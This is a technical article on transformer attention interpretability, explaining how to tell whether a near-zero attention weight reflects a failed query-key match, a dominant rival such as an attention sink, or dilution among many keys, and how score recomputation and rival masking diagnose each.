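# Why a transformer head gives a token almost no attention: failed match or stronger rivals

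## What a near-zero attention weight can mean

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a vector of numbers for each token, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the operation that carries information from one token's vector to another's. Every layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel with different learned parameters. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can attend to.

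A head often gives a particular token almost none of its total attention. The token may not match what the head responds to at that point in the text. It may also match well but still receive little attention, because another token scores higher or because many others each receive a little. The attention weight that most tools display can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at how the head computes it.

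### From scores to weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the attention formula that most later models have kept. From each token's vector a head computes three new ones. The query represents the position that is collecting information. The key works as a label for a token, in the description that *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) gives, and the value holds the content that the head passes on. For a query q and the key k_j of token j, the score is their dot product divided by the square root of d, the number of dimensions in each:

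s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

Vaswani and colleagues used 64 dimensions per head. They added the division because they suspected that large dot products push the next step, the softmax, into a region where training signals almost vanish. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

The denominator sums over every visible key, so the weights of one query add up to 1. In a model that generates text from left to right, a causal mask hides all later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

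All visible keys other than j are the rivals of j. They share what j does not get, 1 − a_j. Dividing a_j by that amount cancels the common denominator, and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of the weight:

log( a_j / (1 − a_j) ) = s_j − log Σ_(k≠j) e^(s_k)

The last term is the log-sum-exp of the rivals' scores. It acts as a soft maximum, never falling below the highest rival score and rising with each added rival. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the same difference the margin. They count a token as retrieved when its weight reaches some threshold τ, which happens exactly when the margin reaches log(τ/(1 − τ)). A weight of one half needs a margin of 0. A weight of 0.0025 corresponds to a margin of about −6, but the token's own score could still be high or low, because the margin is only the difference between the two terms.

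Mathematically, the softmax gives every visible key some weight, because e^x is positive for every finite x. An exact zero appears only where a mask has removed the key or where the weight is too small for the computer's number format and underflows. In *Softpick*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) trained two language models with the ordinary softmax and found exact zeros in about 4.5% and 4.3% of the positions that the causal mask leaves open, all from underflow. An "ignored" token is therefore one with a weight near zero. What counts as near zero also depends on prompt length, since an even share is 0.01 among 100 keys and 0.00001 among 100,000.

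A common rival is the attention sink, a token, usually the first in the sequence, that receives much of a head's attention whatever its content. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* recounts the work that borrowed the term from the sink node of graph theory. In their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a sink must carry little information as well as receive a high weight.

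Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B falls on the marker that opens the sequence. In the much smaller GPT-2, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured an average weight of 0.563 on the first position across all heads in layers 4 to 11. Many heads therefore normally give near-zero weight to everything else.

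A sink can be something other than a token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add one learned number per head to the softmax denominator, and *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that 34% to 48% of the attention in gpt-oss-20b goes to that extra term. The weights on actual tokens then add up to less than 1, and an analyst computing a token's log-odds has to count the extra term among its rivals.

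### The same weight from three sets of scores

The rows below are invented, but each follows from the formula. "Ordinary keys" are the keys of tokens unrelated to the head's query. Their typical score is the reference score, set to 0. This choice is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

| Row | Score of the studied token | Rivals | Log-sum-exp of the rivals | Weight of the token | Weight without the sink |
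|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | sink at 12, 98 ordinary keys at 0 | 12.0 | 0.0025 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | sink at 5.72, 98 ordinary keys at 0 | 6.0 | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| C | 6 | no sink, about 162,850 ordinary keys at 0 | 12.0 | 0.0025 | no sink to remove |

In row A the token contributes e^6, or about 403, to the denominator, which is 403 times what an ordinary key contributes. The sink contributes e^12, or about 162,755, and gets 99.7% of the weight. Without the sink, the token would get about 80%. This is *rival dominance*, in which the token scores well above ordinary keys but gets little weight because one or more rivals score higher still, as the sink does here, or because there are very many rivals.

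Row B would look much the same on an attention map, with one bright column for the sink (about 75% of the weight) and the rest dark. But the token contributes 1 to the denominator, as much as each ordinary key. Deleting the sink raises the token's weight to 1/99, the same as every ordinary key's. In a *mismatch* like this, the token scores no higher than ordinary keys, so it would get no more than an ordinary share even without its strongest rivals.

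Every rival in row C scores 0, which is 6 below the token, but there are 162,850 of them. Together they get as much weight as one key with a score of 12, because the natural logarithm of 162,850 is 12.0. This is *dilution*, the form of rival dominance in which very many weak rivals take the weight. Bansal and colleagues prove that if m rivals score no more than Δ below the token, the token's weight cannot exceed 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)). With m = 162,850 and Δ = 6, the bound is 0.0025, which equals the token's actual weight because all the rivals are exactly 6 below it. To get half the attention, the token would need a lead of 12 over that many equal rivals, compared with 4.6 over 98 of them. A token's weight can therefore fall to almost nothing as the prompt grows, even if the match between query and key stays the same.

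Papers use "dilution" loosely. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) applies it to any attention lost to distractors, and proves that the loss becomes severe when many distractors score close to the useful tokens. *FocuSFT* (2026) also includes attention lost to sinks and favoured positions, which would make row A a case of dilution too. The narrow sense is worth keeping because the repairs differ. Row A has one key to remove, while dilution in the narrow sense involves many thousands.

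Rivals can also be ordinary content words. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for what they call distractor keys. They worked with features, directions in the model's internal vectors that tend to stand for something recognisable. For a query feature and a key feature that together promote some output, they checked whether another key feature scores higher with the same query and makes that output less likely. In their example, a Canadian city earlier in the text makes "English" more likely after "speaks", but "Montreal" makes it less likely.

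Such distractors are common even in the first layer, though the paper gives their frequency as over a fourth of features in one place and over a third in another. These figures count possible rivalries, and only a small share of the examples that contained the promoting pair also contained the distractor. The distractor's value also lowers the output, so a weaker output does not by itself show how much attention the original key lost.

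### What would restore attention

The diagnoses differ in what one would have to change. Raising the token's own score always increases its weight. Adding 6 to it in any of the three rows brings the weight to about one half. An experiment that boosts the match between query and key, and then finds more attention on the token, therefore does not show why the attention was missing.

Removing rivals works only in some cases. In row A, removing one key is enough. In row C, removing any one key has no measurable effect, and removing half of them only doubles the weight to 0.005. The token reaches a weight of one half when about 400 rivals remain. In row B, removing the sink raises the token only to an ordinary share. The comparison is meaningful only if the ordinary keys stay in place, because a token with no rivals gets a weight of 1 however poorly it matches.

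Dilution can be reduced at inference by changing either of the two terms in the log-odds. One way is to change the similarity between query and key. *Make Each Token Count* shows that deleting the stored keys and values of distractors also works, provided the deletions remove proportionally more of the distractors' attention than of the useful tokens'. Bansal and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that any successful remedy at inference must change query-key similarity, although their argument does hold against having a model generate more text with the same parameters, which is their target.

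Real scores will often fall between the rows. If the token scores 2, a sink scores 7.96 and 98 ordinary keys score 0, the token's weight is again 0.0025. Without the sink it would be 0.07, about seven times an ordinary key's share but still a small part of the total. The token matches weakly, and a strong rival also takes most of the weight it would otherwise have had. The softmax has no threshold above which a score counts as "well above" ordinary keys, so in a mixed case it is better to report both the token's lead over the reference score and the log-sum-exp of its rivals than to choose one explanation.

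A score can also fall below the reference. A token at −1.4 among 98 ordinary keys at 0, with no sink, also has a weight of 0.0025, a quarter of an even share. This is a mismatch by the definition above, since the token scores no higher than ordinary keys, but the cause is different because something about this query and key pushes the score down.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports heads with such negative contributions in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke each score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. When the prompt asks whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour word back to "banana". The pairing of yellow with banana raises the score, and the pairing of red with banana lowers it. When the researchers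 weakened a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one on the query side, these heads attended less to "banana" and the model's answer flipped from yes to no. Other terms may outweigh a negative contribution, but when it does bring the whole score below the reference, the low weight comes from a specific reaction to the token's content.

### Reading too much into a low weight

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, gives the usual reading of attention: the weights ["]say which addresses match the request".

 

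That line from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is an adequate short explanation of the formula. Applied to a near-zero weight, however, it leads to the claim "this head does not respond to this token", which is true of row B but false of rows A and C. The token in row A scores far above the ordinary keys and would take 80% of the attention if one other key were absent.

Heat maps make this mistake easy. In row A, the studied token's weight of 0.0025 is about 400 times an ordinary key's 0.000006, but both appear as the same shade of black. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out more generally that much of the variation in scores is among low scores, and that the softmax flattens this variation to almost nothing. Some experimental evidence suggests that useful information is lost at this step. In the tests of *RCStat* (2025), attribution, which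 traces an output back to parts of the prompt, was less accurate when heads were chosen by their attention weights than when they were chosen by their scores before the softmax.

The claim also generalizes from one reading to the whole head. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends very sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token of the sequence. Anyone who sampled that head at a position without a preceding apostrophe would see near-zero weights on almost every token, and could easily dismiss the head even though it has a clear and specific trigger.

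## Reading the scores before the softmax

Reading a head's scores takes less work than any other way to tell row A from row B, because it needs only one run of the model and no changes to it. It works only if the analyst recovers the scores that entered the softmax and measures them against a sensible baseline.

### Recovering the scores

Most software for running transformers does not return the scores. Fused attention kernels are GPU routines that do the whole attention calculation in one pass, and they never store the full table of scores. Slower implementations usually return only the attention weights. The analyst therefore has to capture the head's queries and keys and recompute the scores from them.

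Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product then depends on the distance between the two tokens, so queries and keys taken from before the rotation give the wrong scores. Some models also rescale every query and key to a standard size (query-key normalisation), and many let several heads share one set of keys. The *position_embeddings_attention module* in TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models, accounts for all three. It repeats the attention calculation step by step and gives access to the rotated queries and keys, the scores and the weights.

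A model may change the scores again between the dot product and the softmax. Score capping replaces each score s with c·tanh(s/c), which keeps it between −c and c. The genomics model in alphagenome-pytorch's *Source code for alphagenome_pytorch.attention* has a cap of 5. Under that cap, a token at 6 and a sink at 12 would enter the softmax at 4.17 and 4.92, and the sink would get about twice the token's weight instead of 403 times. An analyst who left out the cap would greatly overestimate how strongly the sink competes with the token. TransformerLens' *abstract attention* documentation describes another easily missed step. One family of GPT-2 models divides its scores by the layer number, so leaving out the division makes scores from the twelfth layer 12 times too large.

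Comparing the softmax of the recomputed scores with the model's own attention weights catches most of these errors. The recomputation should use 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, which is coarse for a quantity that goes into an exponential.

### Why a raw score has no meaningful zero

Adding a constant c to every score of one query changes none of its weights, because the same factor appears above and below the line:

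e^(s_j + c) / Σ_k e^(s_k + c) = e^c · e^(s_j) / (e^c · Σ_k e^(s_k)) = a_j

This property is called shift invariance. Adding one vector u to every key has exactly this effect on the scores:

q · (k_j + u) / √d = s_j + (q · u) / √d

The last term is the same for every key, so a suitable u can shift all of a query's scores equally, making them all positive or all negative, without changing the attention weights.

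Many models learn such a vector, called the key bias, in training and add it to every key. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) replaced the key biases of two older language models, RoBERTa and BART, with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. Across 100 Wikipedia sentences, the numbers in the final layer changed by no more than 0.0001, which the researchers attributed to rounding. Random query biases, which do not cancel, changed them by up to 100 in the smaller RoBERTa. In a sentiment test, the larger RoBERTa kept its accuracy of 96.4% with random key biases but fell to 70.1% with random query biases.

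Conversely, as *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) points out, two sets of finite scores give identical weights only if they differ by a single constant. Any change in the differences between the scores in a row therefore changes the weights, while the scores' overall level and sign carry no information about attention. For example, a key with a score of −3 takes over 99.9% of the weight if the other 99 keys are at −15.

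A bias vector added to the keys before the rotation does not cancel, because it turns with each key's position and so its product with the query differs from key to key. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives the resulting position-dependent term. This term can matter in practice. In an experiment on the blog kexue.fm, models with and without the bias had similar accuracy at 512 tokens (52.8% and 52.4%), but at 4,096 tokens the model with the bias scored 39.6% and the one without it 17.9%. The blogger warned that repeated runs might give quite different results at the longer lengths. A constant added before a score cap does not cancel either, because the cap compresses high scores more than moderate ones.

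### What the scores add to the weights

Within one row, the weights already contain every difference between scores. The logarithm of a weight is the score minus the log-sum-exp of the whole row, and this second term is the same for all keys, so

log a_i − log a_j = s_i − s_j

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers. On average, a key's score rose by 1.236 when its number rose by 1, so each number received about e^1.236, or 3.44, times the attention of the number below it. The difference in scores can be recovered from the two weights alone, because it equals the logarithm of their ratio. In row A, the same calculation for the studied token and an ordinary key gives a difference of 6.

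Raw scores therefore add no information to a row of unrounded weights, but they become useful when the software has rounded small weights to zero. The smallest positive number in float16, another 16-bit format, is 2^(−24), or about 6 in 100 million. Ordinary rounding turns anything below half of that, 2^(−25), into zero. The natural logarithm of 2^(−25) is −17.3, so a key's weight rounds to zero when its score is more than 17.3 below the log-sum-exp of its row.

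Suppose a sink scores 24, the studied token 6 and 98 ordinary keys 0. The token's true weight is about 1.5 in 100 million and an ordinary key's is about 4 in 100 billion. Float16 stores both as zero, so only the scores show that the token leads the ordinary keys by 6. Some hardware also sets every float16 number below 2^(−14), about 0.00006, to zero, so a weight vanishes once its score is more than about 9.7 below the log-sum-exp. A table printed to four decimals loses even more detail and shows the weight of every ordinary key in row A as zero.

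### Measuring from a reference score

Since only differences count, the token's score needs something to be compared with. Subtracting a reference score b from both terms of the log-odds leaves the total unchanged:

log( a_j / (1 − a_j) ) = (s_j − b) − ( log Σ_(k≠j) e^(s_k) − b )

The first bracket is the token's lead over ordinary keys, and the second is its rivals' level above those same keys. If every score in the row rises by 10, b rises by 10 too, so neither bracket changes.

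Rows A and B have the same log-odds of −6.0, but the split differs. In row A, the token leads the ordinary keys by 6 and its rivals are at 12, which gives 6 minus 12. In row B, the token has no lead, which gives 0 minus 6. The 6 in row B's second bracket doesn't indicate a strong rival, because 98 ordinary keys would reach 4.6 by themselves and the sink adds only the remaining 1.4.

Row C has the same split as row A, 6 minus 12, even though all its rivals are weak. The rows differ in the score of their strongest rival, which is 12 above the reference in row A and equal to the reference in row C. To interpret a row fully, we therefore need the token's lead, the log-sum-exp of the rivals and the strongest rival's score.

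### Choosing the reference

*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) uses the row mean for the split. It subtracts the mean score of all visible keys from each score and calls the result the energy field. By the identity above, this also equals the log-weight minus the mean log-weight. In one head of Llama-3.2-1B, reading 256 tokens of Dickens, the first token scored 6.1 above the row mean on average, and the current token scored 1.5 above it. A key 6.1 above the mean gets about 450 times the weight of a key at the mean.

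The row mean is convenient because it requires no decision about which keys are ordinary, but it includes the sink and the studied token. This hardly matters in row A, where they raise the mean of 100 keys from 0 to 0.18. With only eight ordinary keys, the same two tokens would raise it to 1.8, and the token's lead would shrink from 6 to 4.2. Averaging only the ordinary keys is therefore safer, as long as they are chosen by content before anyone looks at their scores. Choosing keys because they score low would make almost any token look like a good match.

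Very low scores also pull down the mean, even though they have almost no effect on the attention. If 10 of 98 ordinary keys score −20 and the rest score 0, the mean is about −2, and a token at 0 seems to have a lead of 2. The median is still 0.

A larger difficulty arises when a head's scores depend on distance. In an invented example, a head tends to score recent tokens higher. Sixty recent ordinary keys score 3, 38 distant ones score −2, a sink scores 8.2, and the studied token, which is also distant, scores 2.5. The token's weight is again 0.0025.

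| Reference | b | Token's lead | Level of rivals | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all ordinary keys | 3 | −0.5 | 5.5 | mismatch |
| Mean of all ordinary keys | 1.1 | 1.4 | 7.4 | weak match with strong rivals |
| Ordinary keys at a similar distance | −2 | 4.5 | 10.5 | rival dominance |
| The sink | 8.2 | −5.7 | 0.3 | undecided |

The median is the right comparison for predicting what the head would do without the sink. Removing the sink raises the token's weight to 0.010, an even share among the 99 remaining keys, so the low weight reflects a mismatch. The comparison with distant keys shows that the mismatch comes from the token's position. Its content suits the query well, since it gets 90 times the weight of an ordinary key at that distance, but its position lowers its score. If moving the token among the recent keys raised its score by 5, as it does for ordinary keys, it would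 get about 27% of the attention even with the sink in place. Both figures are useful to someone deciding whether to move a passage closer to the question in a prompt.

The sink is a poor reference for this diagnosis because the studied token scores almost equally far below it in opposite cases, by 6 in row A and 5.72 in row B. The gap does show how much the token's score must rise to equal the sink's.

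The token's score can also be compared with its scores under other queries, after subtracting each row's own reference. Lee's plots contain vertical stripes, which are keys that score consistently high or low for every query in the head. If the token is in a low stripe, its low score is not specific to this query. A token that scores 5 above the reference under other queries but only equals it under this one suggests that something about this query lowers the score.

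### Distance, query size and prompt length

No general correction for distance can remove the effect of rotary encoding on scores. *LLM Biases* (2026) compares two identical keys at different distances from the query. Their scores differ, but the distances alone do not determine which is higher, because each score is a sum of oscillating terms whose size and phase depend on the content of the query and key. It is therefore better to compare a token's score with those of ordinary keys at a similar distance from the same query than with the head's average distance curve, though the content of those keys differs from the token's. The most direct check is to move the token within the prompt and read its score again, although this may also change the vectors that reach the head.

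ALiBi, a simpler position scheme, subtracts a penalty m(t − j) from the score, where t is the query's position, j is the key's position and m is a fixed slope. The −mt term is the same for every key in the row, so it cancels in the softmax. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) uses this to rewrite the penalty as a bonus, mj, that grows with the key's position. The raw scores in the two forms differ by mt, which grows along the prompt, but the weights and the score differences between near and distant keys are the same.

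Query length is another source of error when comparing scores between prompts. Scaling up a query vector multiplies every score in its row by the same factor, which changes the attention weights, unlike adding a constant. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes this factor as an inverse temperature, since a larger one sharpens the distribution but keeps the order of the keys. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) fitted a simplified score formula to five attention heads and found a positive query-side factor in every prompt tested, so in that approximation the query affected how sharp the attention was but not the order of the keys.

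If a second prompt halves the length of the query in row A, the token's lead falls from 6 to 3, but the sink's lead falls from 12 to 6, so the token's weight rises from 0.0025 to about 0.039. An analyst comparing only the token's lead in the two prompts would conclude that the match had become worse, although the query and key point in the same directions as before. Dividing the lead by the length of the query, or by the spread of the ordinary keys' scores, corrects for the change in query length. The undivided numbers still determine the weights in each prompt.

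When two runs contain the same tokens, one can subtract one run's scores from the other's at each position. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this for a model with and without an artificially injected concept. The attention changes only if the scores change by different amounts at different positions, because an equal change everywhere cancels in the softmax. The paper also splits each change into a part from the altered query and a part from the altered key, then subtracts one part or the other from the scores to see how far the attention moves.

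In dilution, the second bracket of the split grows with prompt length. If m ordinary keys all score b, their log-sum-exp is b + log m, so a thousand keys add 6.9 to b, ten thousand add 9.2 and a hundred thousand add 11.5. A token that leads the ordinary keys by 6 and has no other rivals gets 29% of the attention among a thousand of them, 3.9% among ten thousand and 0.4% among a hundred thousand.

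In practice, ordinary keys have different scores, and the higher ones contribute more to the log-sum-exp. If the scores follow a normal distribution around b with standard deviation σ, the log-sum-exp is roughly b + log m + σ²/2 when m is large. With b = 0 and σ = 2, a thousand ordinary keys give about 8.9, compared with 6.9 if they all scored 0. Subtracting only log m would leave a surplus of 2, which looks like a modest rival even though no single key produces it.

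Some models counter the effect of length by changing the scores. Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026), in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, describe earlier work that multiplies the usual scores by the logarithm of the sequence length. With this scaling, a lead of 6 among a thousand keys becomes a lead of 8 among ten thousand, and the log-odds fall from −0.9 to −1.2 instead of −3.2. The same query and key therefore have different scores in short and long prompts, so an analyst has to include the length factor when recomputing the scores and remove it when comparing how well the query and key match.

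### Negative scores in a study of sparse autoencoder features

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed attention scores without running any prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors into features. Liu and Deng took the direction that each feature writes into those vectors, passed it through the next layer's query and key matrices, and calculated a score for every pair of features in every head. Their formula has no rotation, so it describes a query and key at the same position.

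For each query feature, they averaged the scores over all key features, and summed these averages for each head. In two Gemma-2 models, the totals were negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were negative in almost every layer, which seemed to mean that its features repelled each other. Liu and Deng correctly replied that the softmax is shift-invariant, so only relative differences matter.

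They then compared the absolute size of the totals. Llama's were also largest in the middle layers, so they concluded that both families follow the same pattern across depth, with aligned queries and keys in Gemma-2 and opposed ones in Llama. This does not follow, because the softmax discards the average over all keys in each row, which makes the size of that average as arbitrary as its sign. Adding the same vector to every key could make Llama's totals positive, or move their peak to another layer, without changing any attention weights. The spread of scores within each row would have been a better measure, since such a shift leaves it unchanged.

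A later comparison in the paper has the same weakness. Liu and Deng ranked features by the sum of each one's ten highest scores as a query, and found that features tied to recognisable words usually rank lower in Gemma-2. The sum includes each row's arbitrary constant, so subtracting a reference from every row could change the ranking.

Liu and Deng's search for specialised features avoids the problem because it applies the softmax to each row first. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten highest-weighted keys took more than 95% of its attention. On average, 53.8% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B met this condition. Liu and Deng also removed specialists while the models processed real text, and compared the effect with removing non-specialist features of similar size. Removing the specialist changed the head's attention more in at least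 93% of pairs at every layer they sampled.

Liu and Deng suggest several reasons for the gap between the models, including the number of competing features, which is 32,768 for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B. Doubling the number of ordinary rivals adds only 0.69 to their log-sum-exp. Removing half of Llama's weaker rivals would therefore have about the same effect as lowering the threshold from 95% to 90%, and at 90% the share of specialists in Llama is still only 11.7%. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as the tendency of larger autoencoders to split one feature into several weaker ones, which they also propose.

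## Masking the rival keys

A head's scores already imply where its attention would go without a given rival. In rival masking, the analyst picks a head and a query and sets the scores of the chosen rivals to minus infinity, so the softmax divides all the attention among the remaining keys. The causal mask hides later tokens the same way, so the test usually needs only a small change to the mask.

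### Why a higher weight proves nothing

Call the set of masked rivals R, their combined attention weight A_R, and the original softmax denominator Z. If the other scores stay fixed, masking takes the rivals' terms out of the denominator, which shrinks to (1 − A_R)·Z. Each surviving key j then gets

a_j′ = e^(s_j) / ((1 − A_R)·Z) = a_j / (1 − A_R)

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, apply this formula to finished attention weights. They set the sink's weight to zero and divide every other weight by the sum of the remaining weights, which gives the same result as setting the sink's score to minus infinity before the softmax.

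Every remaining weight grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − A_R), so the studied token's weight rises whether or not it matches the query. In row B, the factor is 4.1, and the token rises from 0.0025 to 0.010, which is only the even share of 1/99 that every ordinary key also gets. In row A, the factor is 326, and the token ends at 0.80 while each ordinary key ends at 0.002.

The useful result is therefore the ratio of the token's weight to an ordinary key's. This ratio is 403 in row A and 1 in row B, and masking doesn't change either value.

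The analyst can calculate this from the existing weights without running the model again. The token in row A has a weight of 0.00247, and all keys other than the sink share 0.00307, so masking the sink gives the token a weight of 0.00247/0.00307, or 0.80. The weights must be precise, since rounding the sink's weight to 0.997 changes the result to 0.82. In the earlier example with a sink score of 24, float16 stores the sink's weight as 1 and the rest as 0, so the division is undefined. Masking inside the softmax still gives 0.80 because it uses the scores.

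OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, which MIT HAN Lab describes as the same for all tokens. Masking the first token does not remove this rival, so the analyst has to leave the term out of the denominator.

### What running the model onward adds

Masking produces new evidence once the model runs from the edited head to its final output. The analyst needs to measure something the studied token's content should affect, such as the log-probability of an answer that appears only at that token. With the rivals masked, the head in row A passes on 80% of the token's value vector instead of 0.25%. If the answer becomes more likely, and the controls below rule out a side effect of the edit, the token held usable information that the head had barely passed on.

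If the output in row A does not change, the diagnosis of rival dominance still stands, because it is about the attention weights. The output may stay the same because another head already supplies the same information, or because the token's value vector contains nothing relevant to the answer.

In row B, the token still gets only 1/99 of the attention, so we can learn little about it from a change in the output. Most of the change must come from losing the sink's value or from the 98 ordinary keys, whose contributions have also quadrupled.

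### Which rivals to mask, and where

Editing a single head at a single query is enough to explain why that head ignores a token there. The identity then holds exactly, because the layer computes its queries and keys before the edit takes effect. Masking the rival in all heads and many layers tests more broadly whether the model as a whole would use the token, and is more likely to show an effect when several heads share the same work. But the token vectors change after the first edited layer, so later heads compute new scores. The analyst has to measure those scores again, because part of any rise in the token's weight may come from a better match.

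The effects of single-layer edits do not simply add up either. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, studied a robot policy, a network that plans a robot's next 50 actions. In one experiment they spread attention evenly over the tokens for those actions and measured how much the planned actions still differed from one another. Doing this in a single layer left 59% to 101% of the original variation, depending on the layer, while doing it in all 18 layers left 2%.

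An edit that covers every query also needs an exception for the first token, which can attend only to itself under a causal mask. Masking the first token's key for its own query would leave the softmax with no keys to distribute attention over.

The analyst can also lower a rival's score to the reference score instead of masking it, which turns the rival into one more ordinary key. For a single sink, the two edits give nearly the same result: masking the sink gives the token in row A a weight of 0.805, and lowering the sink's score gives it 0.803. The results can differ more when the edit covers all 99 rivals. Masking them all gives the token a weight of 1 in either row, while lowering only the rivals above the reference score to that level gives it 0.80 in row A and 0.010 in row B.

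*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) uses a weaker edit in image generators, typically subtracting 10 from a sink's score. That would be enough in row A, where the token's attention would rise to 0.79. But with a sink score of 24, the same penalty would leave the token's attention at 0.0003, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the token does not match.

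*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses an adjustable version of masking. Adding log η to the sink's score, with η between 0 and 1, is equivalent to multiplying its weight by η and then renormalising. An analyst can lower η in steps and see when the output starts to change. In row A, setting η to 0.5 only doubles the token's weight, to 0.005. The token's weight reaches one half when η is about 0.002.

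Multiplying the score itself is less reliable. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) measured each input token's importance by multiplying its scores by 0.1 in every head and layer, and found that this softer suppression worked better than masking the token. But the effect depends on where the scores' zero lies, which is arbitrary. In row A, multiplying by 0.1 would lower the sink from 12 to 1.2. If every score in the row were 20 lower, attention would be the same, but the sink would be at −8. Multiplying by 0.1 would then raise it to −0.8 and make it more dominant. Subtracting the reference score before multiplying avoids the problem.

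When several rivals are strong, masking only the first can leave a good match hidden. Suppose the token scores 6, ten rivals score 9 and 89 ordinary keys score 0.

| Rivals at 9 removed | Token's weight | Weight of each ordinary key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0049 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.0055 | 0.00001 |
| 9 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.002 |

After the first removal, the token has 403 times the weight of an ordinary key but still less than an even share of 1/99. Removing rivals in order of size, and recording both weights at each step, shows how many keys must be removed before the token gets much attention. Under dilution, the token's attention does not jump as keys are removed. The analyst should stop once only ordinary keys remain besides the token.

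Editing the text is another option, and the only one without access to the model's internals. It avoids creating unusual gaps in the model's attention. But deleting a passage removes it from every head and layer, shifts the positions of later tokens, and changes the vectors of all tokens that would have attended to it. Masking keeps the text and positions intact, though the gaps it leaves in attention become important when the masked filler is long. Masking is therefore the cleaner edit for studying a single head.

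### How masking a sink enlarges the head's output

An attention sink usually has a small value vector, so a head that puts nearly all its attention there adds little to the model's computation. Masking such a sink removes almost no content but hands its weight to keys with values of normal size. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, derive the effect of removing any set of keys. In the notation used here, with v̄_R for the weighted mean of the removed values and v̄_rest for that of the surviving ones, the head's output changes by

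A_R · (v̄_rest − v̄_R)

If the analyst removes the rivals' contributions but leaves the surviving weights unchanged, the output changes by −A_R·v̄_R. Renormalising therefore disturbs the output less when the mean values of the removed and surviving tokens are close, and more when the removed values are near zero.

In language-model experiments, Mudarisov and his colleagues found that renormalising often let a model keep its performance with far fewer tokens. They kept the tokens with the highest weights, which always included any dominant sink, so their result does not apply to removing the sink itself.

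In row A, masking multiplies the non-sink part of the output by 326. If the sink's value vector is zero, that part is the entire output. The new output is a weighted average of the remaining value vectors, so it cannot be longer than the longest of them, and it may be no larger than what this head produces when it attends to an ordinary word. But later layers do not normally receive such an output at this point in the text, and masking the sink everywhere can make many nearly inactive heads produce one at once.

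*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows how damaging it can be to remove a sink. The obvious way to process endless text with limited memory is to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the last 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, was 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 reduced it to 5.40.

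"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" attributes the collapse to the softmax, since dropping the first tokens removes most of the denominator and pushes the other weights far from their usual values. The content of those tokens mattered little. When four line breaks replaced them, the model still attended heavily to the line breaks, and perplexity was 5.60. Rewriting the start of a prompt is therefore a poor way to remove a sink, because the new first tokens can become the sink instead.

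*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) says perplexity jumps "by orders of magnitude". That is right for the Llama-2 models and for MPT-7B, whose perplexity rose from 15 to 460, but Falcon-7B's rose only from 12.1 to 17.9. The effect also depends on training. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens in small models they had trained (160 million parameters), perplexity rose from 18 to 28 in an ordinary model, but to 1,235 in one that had learned to use a dedicated sink token.

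Dropping tokens removes both their keys and their values, so these perplexities can't distinguish the effect of losing the sink's content from the effect of the other weights growing. Fesser and colleagues separated the two effects in a small network whose single attention head had to leave certain tokens unchanged. At those tokens, the head put 99.29% of its attention on a dedicated first token whose value, as it reached the rest of the network, was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary one.

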